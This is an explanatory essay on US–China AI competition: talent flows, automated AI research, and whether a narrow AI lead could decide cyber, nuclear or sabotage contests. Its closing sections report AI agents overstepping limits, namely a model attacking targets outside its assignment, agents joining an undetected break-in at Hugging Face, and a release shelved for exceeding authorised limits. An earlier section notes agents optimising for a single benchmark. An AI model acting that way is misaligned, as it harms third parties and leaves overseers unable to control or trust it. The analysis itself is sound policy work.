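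In June 2026 the Hoover Institution published an update covering 356 authors. Among those with known affiliations, 53.5 per cent had spent their whole careers at Chinese institutions, almost the same proportion as before. Of the authors who had moved between countries, 70.3 per cent ended up in China.

These figures are less exact than they look. Zegart and Johnston's list of American affiliations includes Boston Children's Hospital, Pfizer and FuelCell Energy, which are unlikely employers for people who build language models. Many Chinese names are identical in Latin letters, so OpenAlex has probably merged the profiles of some DeepSeek employees with those of other people. This would make the authors look more international than they are and inflate their citation counts. The finding that authors with American experience are the most accomplished could partly result from this error. The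 data could also understate foreign experience, since someone who studied abroad but published nothing there would appear to have spent their whole career in China.

The Economist found that none of R1's core contributors had a degree from outside China. Zegart and Johnston, however, found that half of the 28 long-serving DeepSeek authors with known affiliations had spent time abroad. Both findings could be right, because they cover different groups and time abroad may be a visit or internship rather than a degree, but misidentified researchers could also explain the difference. Even so, DeepSeek is good evidence that China can train frontier researchers at home.

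### Who is moving

Most Chinese researchers who were already in the United States have stayed there. In Sheehan and Zhuang's group of 100 researchers, 87 were still at American institutions in 2025. Among Chinese citizens who earned American science and engineering doctorates in the early 2000s, more than 90 per cent were still in the United States five years later. For more recent graduates the figure is about 83 per cent, according to SCCEI's *China’s Scientific Rise Is Increasingly Fueled by Scientists Coming Home*.

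But fewer Chinese researchers may be coming to the United States. About 20 per cent of Tsinghua University's engineering graduates now apply for American doctorates, down from 50 per cent before the pandemic, according to a university official quoted in VietNamNet's *Lý do các nhà khoa học AI hàng đầu ồ ạt rời*. *Competition for US–China Talent Advantage and the US National Interest* (Simon, 2026) notes that Chinese enrolment in American higher education peaked at 372,000 in 2019. The United States could keep nearly all the Chinese researchers it has now and still fall behind as they retire.

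More researchers are also returning to China. Among Chinese NeurIPS authors with foreign graduate degrees, the share who had returned rose from 12 per cent in 2019 to 28 per cent in 2025. Three recruitment firms said they had moved more than 30 researchers from the United States to China in a year, up from a handful the year before, according to a Financial Times report retold by VietNamNet. These researchers are a tiny part of the workforce, but 30 is a large number if a few exceptional people decide the outcome. Recent returnees include Wu Yonghui, who left Google to lead AI research at ByteDance, and Yao Shunyu, who left OpenAI and became Tencent's chief AI scientist.

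China's factories also attract some people. Will Wang, a former Apple engineer who founded a smart-glasses company in Shenzhen, said in CNA's *The new frontier in the US-China AI race* that he would need to be in Silicon Valley to lead in AI, but in "the heart of hardware" to innovate in devices.

China has had much less success recruiting foreigners. For every 30 Chinese researchers working on AI in the United States in 2025, one researcher in China had moved the other way, according to The Straits Times' *In race with US, China struggles to recruit foreign AI researchers* (2026). Beijing has introduced a visa for scientists and offers generous grants, while the Trump administration has made it harder for American companies to hire foreign researchers.

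Beijing also tries to stop people from leaving. Liu writes that the Chinese authorities reportedly barred the chief executive and chief scientist of Manus from leaving the country. Manus is an AI company that had moved from China to Singapore, and the authorities were investigating its possible sale to Meta. They have also reportedly advised leading AI experts against travelling to the United States. These measures may keep some researchers in China, but they also give researchers abroad a reason not to return.

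### If research skill can be copied

AI systems that can do research might reduce the need for people with ordinary training, since a developer could run many copies of a competent system. The people who direct these systems might then matter more, because a research direction that is 10 per cent more productive is worth one extra researcher to a team of ten, but 1,000 to a team of 10,000.

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tested part of this idea in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, a study for Anthropic. They asked AI agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 to correct ten faults in small models, such as deception and sycophancy (agreeing with a user who is wrong). Five agents worked on each fault. Each agent proposed a training method, spent about 30 minutes training the model on one chip, saw its benchmark scores, and tried again, for up to 48 hours. For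 comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety each had up to eight hours to devise a method. The researchers covered seven of the ten faults.

The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven faults, after an average of 6.4 hours. On deception, the agents closed 85 per cent of the gap between the model's original score and a perfect one, compared with 20 per cent for the humans, according to Anthropic. An agent cost about $4 an hour and a researcher $150. At those rates, five agents working for 48 hours would cost $960, while one researcher working for eight hours would cost $1,200. The agents' cost excludes the chips they used for training.

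Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison favoured the agents. The humans could not test and revise their ideas, and there were only about four human ideas for each fault, while the agents' result was the best of about 150 scored methods. Even if the ideas on both sides had been equally good on average and equally varied, the best of 150 would typically beat the best of four by about 1.6 standard deviations. So the study is good evidence that many attempts and a reliable test can beat experienced researchers' first ideas, but weak evidence that the agents had better ideas. It is also weak evidence about the very best researchers, because people at frontier laboratories may have more time, resources and incentive to develop a strong method.

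Chen and colleagues also tested whether human direction helped. They started 30 runs from a researcher's idea and let the agents choose their own direction in another 30. The two sets did about equally well, which counts against the prediction that a few human directors will matter more. But people had already chosen which faults to correct and how to measure success. Those choices mattered because when the agents worked towards a single benchmark, their improvements did not carry over to other tests.

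An earlier Anthropic experiment showed how hard it can be to apply such results. Wen, Qiu and colleagues reported in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that agents outperformed human researchers at training a strong model with only a weaker model's supervision. The Decoder reported that the gains vanished in production. Chen and colleagues had more success with a model close to production. In about 60 hours, Claude Sonnet 5 brought an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 to 65 per cent on a safety audit, while the version Anthropic released scored 72 per cent. But Sonnet 5 had been optimising for that audit.

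Chen and colleagues warn that their findings may not apply to research that is hard to check. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that much AI safety work is hard to check, and that automated researchers could produce convincing results with errors that neither people nor other agents notice. A person who could spot such errors would be extremely valuable, and more copies of an agent that misses them would not help.

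In research where results can be tested reliably, a country with more chips could run more automated researchers, which would reduce China's advantage from having more graduates. Those graduates would still be useful in factories and hospitals, at least until AI systems could install and maintain equipment themselves.

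## When a narrow technical lead could be decisive

A country may get ahead in AI through a few brilliant people or through thousands of automated researchers, but it still has to turn the lead into an advantage over someone. Having the best model for six months changes little if the owner spends those months testing it. A lead can settle a contest only if all of the following are true:

- It lasts longer than the leader needs to build, field and use the capability.
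- The effect is large and hard to reverse.
- The leader can apply the capability at sufficient scale.
- The rival cannot retaliate, sabotage the project or adapt first.

How hard it is to gain a decisive advantage depends on the goal. As Nick Bostrom uses the term, a decisive advantage must be enough for world domination, and Mateusz points out that countries much stronger than their opponents have failed at much smaller aims. The United States was far more powerful than its opponents in Vietnam and Afghanistan but could not keep the governments it wanted in power. Capturing an island, or stopping someone else from capturing it, requires a much smaller advantage.

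### Lead time and fielding time

Suppose country A develops a model that can break into military networks, and country B develops an equally good one six months later. (The numbers are invented.) If A needs three months to choose targets, gain access to them and train staff, it can attack during the three months before B has its model. If A needs nine months, B gets its model three months before A is ready, and can use it to find and repair the flaws that A was planning to exploit.

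B may need time to respond as well, so the general rule is

window = lead + rival's response time − leader's fielding time

The response time is how long B takes, once it has an equal model, to protect itself or build the same weapon.

| A's fielding time | B responds at once | B takes nine months to respond |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 3-month window | 12-month window |
| 9 months | no window | 6-month window |

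Slow fielding therefore ruins a lead mainly when B can defend itself faster than A can prepare. If B has to build the same weapon and takes just as long, A keeps its whole lead. A's window to act shrinks if B starts to respond before it has an equal model, for example because it sees A building something in satellite images. A also has to complete its operation within the window, so three months is ample for an attack that takes days but not for a war of attrition.

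A six-month lead is realistic, since it falls within the range that AISI and Epoch AI measured for hacking. Three months to field a weapon is optimistic for most military uses. In Kreps, Brundage and colleagues' *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), the political scientist James Fearon expects a lag between almost any AI-generated idea and its use, because engineering, production and military exercises come first. In the same collection, Karl Mueller of RAND assumes that major economies and armed forces would need more than a few years to integrate AGI widely. Fielding can be much faster when new software runs on equipment already in place.

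A country can also lose a long lead without ever using it. The United States had the atomic bomb four years before the Soviet Union and did not attack it. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, says on the 80,000 Hours podcast that American leaders did not think the public would tolerate a surprise nuclear attack, and did not want to be the aggressor in another war.

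### Wonder weapons and systemic shifts

*Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (Mitre, 2025), a statement to a Senate subcommittee based on a paper Mitre wrote with his RAND colleague Joel Predd, describes two ways AGI could change military power. One is a "wonder weapon" that appears suddenly and gives its first owner a large advantage. Mitre's example is a "splendid first cyber strike", an attack so thorough that the victim cannot strike back through its own computers.

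The other is a "systemic shift", in which AI changes what military strength consists of. For example, it could alter the balance between hiding and searching forces, or between precision and mass. Mitre thinks that in this case adopting a technology matters more than inventing it. Britain pioneered aircraft carriers, for instance, but the United States and Japan made the most of them in the Second World War. A lead of a few months could matter a great deal for a wonder weapon but hardly at all for a systemic shift.

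Mitre asked the senators what the government would do if a laboratory announced a model that could do the work of a million programmers, each as capable as the top 1 per cent of human programmers. Getting that much work from the model would require enough chips to run many copies of it, so even a software wonder weapon would depend partly on mass.

### A different answer for each race

A narrow lead is worth more in some of the five races that Kahl and Mitre identify than in others. RAND revisited these races in July 2026 in Jackson's *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, which compares them to the events of a pentathlon. The right-hand column gives a judgement on each race, based on the conditions above.

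| Race | Could a lead of a few months decide it? |
|---|---|
| To develop AGI | Only if the lead grows, or quickly yields a usable weapon |
| To use AI in the armed forces and intelligence | Possibly, in a short conflict with a limited aim |
| To adopt AI across the economy | No, because the gains take years to arrive |
| To supply the world's AI chips, data centres and standards | Rarely, though early customers may be slow to switch |
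| To avoid a "race to the bottom" on safety | No, because one country's accident could harm both |

The race to develop AGI looks most like a sprint, and Kahl and Mitre think the United States has a narrow lead in it. They doubt that being first will be enough, because frontier models are becoming easier for everyone to get. If the leader's progress accelerates before rivals catch up, its lead could grow, but it would still need to put the resulting AI to use.

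A country can have the leading laboratory and still fall behind in military use of AI. Kahl and Mitre say that American security agencies lack early access to the newest models and buy technology slowly, while China's system is built to move commercial technology into its armed forces. If American laboratories were six months ahead but the Pentagon took a year longer than the Chinese military to adopt a new model, China would be six months ahead in the field.

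Jackson argues that even the winner of a sprint to AGI would see the benefits build up only over years, as firms and agencies put the technology to work, and that the harm from accidents and misuse would also build up over years. He borrows Jeffrey Ding's image of a sprint followed by a marathon.

### Cyber operations

Hacking comes closest to meeting all the conditions. A state can run many copies of a hacking model at once on computers it already owns. An attack may take only hours, so a lead of a few months leaves plenty of time to carry one out.

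The best American models completed most of the steps in AISI's simulated network attack. On 1 September 2026 OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, the highest in its safety framework. In the 2025 version of that framework, that level covers models that can, for instance, find and exploit serious unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. OpenAI had first treated a model as "High", one level down, seven months earlier.

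The public version of OpenAI's Astra refuses advanced hacking requests, and Axios reported that only a small group of testers would get the full capabilities. This restriction gives defenders a head start. If rivals need six or seven months to match the model, software companies with early access can use that time to find and fix flaws.

Fixing a software flaw everywhere takes much longer than finding it. Microsoft released a patch in March 2017 for the flaw that the WannaCry worm used, but two months later the worm spread to more than 200,000 computers whose owners had not installed the patch. Hospitals, power companies and armed forces often delay updates because they cannot risk an interruption. An attacker needs only one vulnerable machine, so finding flaws faster may help attackers first, even if it eventually makes software safer.

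A government with the best hacking model also has to choose between fixing flaws and saving them for an attack, at least in software that its rival uses too. American and Chinese organisations use much of the same software. If the United States has a flaw in a widely used browser patched, it protects people in both countries but loses a way into Chinese computers. If it keeps the flaw secret, American computers stay vulnerable too, and a Chinese model may find the flaw a few months later.

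Test results probably overstate what a model could do to a country. A simulated network usually has no staff watching for intruders, and the attacker loses nothing by being noticed. A state has thousands of separate networks, some of them disconnected from the internet, and its engineers can shut systems down or run them by hand. But models can get into real organisations. In July 2026, about 700 OpenAI agents took part in a break-in at the AI company Hugging Face, according to METR's investigation the following month. One company is a much smaller target than a state, but the agents had no government support.

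The effects of cyberattacks also tend to be temporary. Hackers cut power to about 230,000 people in Ukraine in December 2015, and engineers restored it within hours. In February 2022 Russia disabled thousands of Ukrainian satellite modems about an hour before it invaded, and Ukraine still held Kyiv. Fearon thinks a cyberattack would disable a country's military communications only temporarily, so the attacker would have to follow up with physical force while the effect lasted.

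Such an attack could decide the opening of a short war. If China could blind American forces in the Pacific for several days and had an invasion fleet ready, it might take part of Taiwan before they recovered. Fearon accepts that a country could fight much more effectively for a time if it could remove every intruder from its own networks while disabling its enemy's communications, though he does not know whether this is realistic. If both countries had similar abilities, he expects each to have more reason to avoid starting a fight, because neither could be sure that its own systems would work.

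A splendid first cyber strike, meant to prevent any retaliation, would have to do more than disable computers in China. Chinese hackers may already have access to American networks and could act from almost anywhere, so the attacker would also have to find and remove them. Even if the strike prevented China from retaliating through computers, China could still use missiles.

### Nuclear deterrence

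Nuclear weapons limit what any other kind of lead can achieve. A country deters attack if enough of its weapons would survive to devastate the attacker, an ability strategists call a secure second strike. Winter-Levy says the United States and South Korea together have an economy roughly a thousand times the size of North Korea's but have had little success in making its government do things it strongly opposes. Fearon compares conventional war between great powers to a wrestling match, in which strength decides, and a nuclear crisis to an auction, in which each side bids by accepting more risk. The weaker side can win the auction if it cares more about the outcome.

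Even a huge AI-driven advantage in industry or drones would not let the United States safely conquer China, or China the United States, because the other side could retaliate with nuclear weapons. The country in the lead would first have to destroy nearly all its rival's nuclear weapons at once, stop the order to launch them, or shoot down the missiles.

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, founder of the data company Scale AI, warn that AI might allow a country to overcome its rivals' nuclear deterrents. They imagine a "transparent ocean" in which nuclear submarines can no longer hide, and AI systems that pinpoint every mobile missile launcher. They distinguish weapons that would give a country wide superiority but leave nuclear deterrence intact from those that would end deterrence and give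 it a "strategic monopoly".

Submarines would be very hard to find. Radar barely works through seawater, the ocean is noisy, and modern submarines are so quiet that they have occasionally collided with each other. AI could combine faint signals from sonar, magnetic sensors and satellites. But covering the oceans would take an enormous number of sensors, and a defender could jam them or play recordings of submarines underwater as decoys. In a study cited by Winter-Levy, Tom Stefanick expects missile submarines to remain reliable for at least the next 20 years.

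Mobile launchers, large trucks that carry missiles along roads, look more vulnerable. The United States probably already collects more images and intercepted signals than its analysts can study, so a better model could help find the launchers without any new satellites, and China or Russia would struggle to notice the improvement. If the search area shrank enough, the attacker could bombard it with nuclear weapons. This kind of advantage could be fielded quickly and without warning.

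China could also respond quickly by putting nets over roads, building fake trucks or driving the real ones faster, none of which requires advanced AI. An essay from Lawfare makes a similar point about the weapons themselves, noting that the first nuclear bombs contained no computers. A country can therefore be behind in AI and still keep the technology it needs for deterrence.

The attacker also needs near-perfect results. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that it must destroy 110 submarines and launchers, and has a 99 per cent chance of destroying each one. If the chances are independent, it has a 33 per cent chance of destroying them all. At 99.9 per cent per target, that chance rises to 90 per cent, which still leaves one chance in ten of retaliation. Real failures would be linked, because a decoy that fooled the system once might fool it everywhere. The attacker could not measure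 that risk, since nobody can rehearse such a strike against the real targets.

Cutting off the order to retaliate might not work either. Some command bunkers are about 700 metres underground, and British submarines carry a sealed letter from the prime minister with instructions to follow if a nuclear attack has destroyed the country.

The strongest reply to these objections is that AI could make a disarming strike affordable. Pimpale (2026) argues in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* that such a strike has been too expensive rather than impossible, and that AI could make military hardware about ten times cheaper to develop and build by the mid-2030s. The leader could then afford radar satellites that detect submarines by their wakes, underwater drones that follow the submarines, and tens of thousands of interceptors in space. The rival could build more missiles, but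 each would cost more to build than the leader would spend to defeat it.

Pimpale's own figures make this look harder than he suggests. In his example, a missile costs $1 million and an interceptor $10 million, and AI then lowers the interceptor's price a hundredfold, to $100,000. The tenfold fall he predicts would only bring the interceptor to $1 million, the same price as the missile, and the rival could still add cheap decoys. He also examines two rocket companies that spend between 49 and 70 per cent of their money on research and administration. If AI did all that work for nothing, total costs would fall by a factor of two or three. For a tenfold fall, parts and factory work would also have to become three to five times cheaper. He does expect parts to become cheaper, because much of their price also reflects research and testing.

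The satellites and interceptors for a missile shield would take years to build, and the rival would be able to see the work. A country could also get around the shield by smuggling in nuclear devices or delivering them by sea. Russia is already developing a nuclear-powered torpedo, Poseidon, that missile defences could not stop. The United States tracked Soviet submarines unusually well between the 1960s and the 1980s, Winter-Levy says, partly because the Soviet navy was slow to adapt, but never well enough to disarm the Soviet Union. So a narrow lead is very unlikely to make a disarming strike safe. A long lead, or one that turned years of military development into months, would be more dangerous.

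Strategists also disagree about how complete the strike would have to be. Many academics think that losing even a few cities would make victory meaningless. American policy has long been based on the view that destroying part of an enemy's arsenal is worthwhile, because losing two cities is much better than losing twenty. A leader who believed this might take more risks with an imperfect advantage, and a rival who feared such a strike might build more weapons or put them on higher alert.

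### Sabotaging the leader

Rivals can act before the leader finishes. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a country close to dominance would threaten the others because it could either dictate terms to them or lose control of its AI, which might then harm everyone. The others would therefore try to disable the project. Hendrycks and colleagues call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

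The sabotage could escalate from spying to secret interference with training, then to open cyberattacks on data centres or their power supplies, and finally to missile strikes. The leader could bury its data centres, but this would take three to five times as long as building ordinary ones and would not stop hackers or disloyal employees. Hendrycks and colleagues think that MAIM already describes the situation between the United States and China. To keep it from turning into war, they want countries to say clearly what would provoke sabotage, put data centres far from cities, and allow inspections.

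Sabotage would hurt a narrow lead most. Training a new model takes about three months, so an attack that quietly ruined one training run could halve a six-month lead. Pimpale warns that interference works only if it comes early, because the leader will eventually have models good enough to keep it ahead. The leader could store copies of those models in many places, so that some would survive a strike on one data centre.

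*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) finds that the standoff is stable only under rather delicate conditions. Security must be weak enough for countries to see and interfere with each other's progress, but strong enough to keep models away from terrorists and criminals. Both conditions are easier to meet while frontier training needs many thousands of advanced chips in large buildings. If better algorithms let a developer reach the same level with far fewer chips, rivals might not notice the project until it was too late to stop it.

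Mueller doubts some assumptions about motives. China might prefer to let American companies reach AGI first, then steal the results and use them better, in which case sabotage would cut off its own source of technology. He also notes that threats of retaliation work poorly against an attacker who expects to stay anonymous. And when an attack takes few resources, a country may try it even if it will probably fail. This weakens the comparison with nuclear deterrence, which works because a first strike is obvious and the punishment is catastrophic. Such sabotage might become routine without persuading either country to slow down.

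It is also unclear what should trigger an attack. If a model gets a little better every month, there is no event as obvious as a missile launch to respond to. Mueller stresses that leaders would act on their beliefs about a rival's AI, and those beliefs might be wrong. Fearon thinks the main belief behind such attacks is mistaken, because being first to AGI would not let a country escape nuclear retaliation. If leaders accepted his argument, they would have much less reason to race or to sabotage each other. But a leader who was only 90 per cent convinced might still feel that waiting was too dangerous.

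### A lead its owner cannot trust

Being first is also dangerous if the system is unreliable. Hendrycks and colleagues recall that before the first atomic test, the physicist Arthur Compton would accept no more than about a three-in-a-million chance of igniting the atmosphere. They fear that officials in an AI race would accept a 10 per cent or greater chance of losing control, because falling behind would seem even worse. They also think a country would probably lose control if it let AI improve itself at full speed with today's safeguards. That is their judgement rather than a measurement, but even a country that disagrees could worry about giving an unpredictable system access to its weapons.

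Smaller failures could erase a narrow lead without any catastrophe. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the leader gains 10 units of value a year from AI and loses 4 to accidents and misuse, while a follower that starts six months later gains 10 and loses only 3. The follower would overtake the leader in total value three and a half years after the leader started. Jackson argues on similar grounds that managing AI risk well could let a country that lost the early race win the longer competition.

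More capable models do not always follow their instructions more closely. The Next Web reported AISI tests in which an early version of Astra, with OpenAI's hacking filters switched off, attacked simulated targets outside its assignment in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. Reuters reported that OpenAI later shelved the planned public release of GPT-6.1 Astra because it did not reliably stay within its authorised limits. OpenAI did not find out that its own agents had probably carried out the attack on Hugging Face until 20 July, a week after it ended. If a state's agents broke into a rival's military network during a crisis, the government might have less than a week to find out and persuade the rival that it was an accident.
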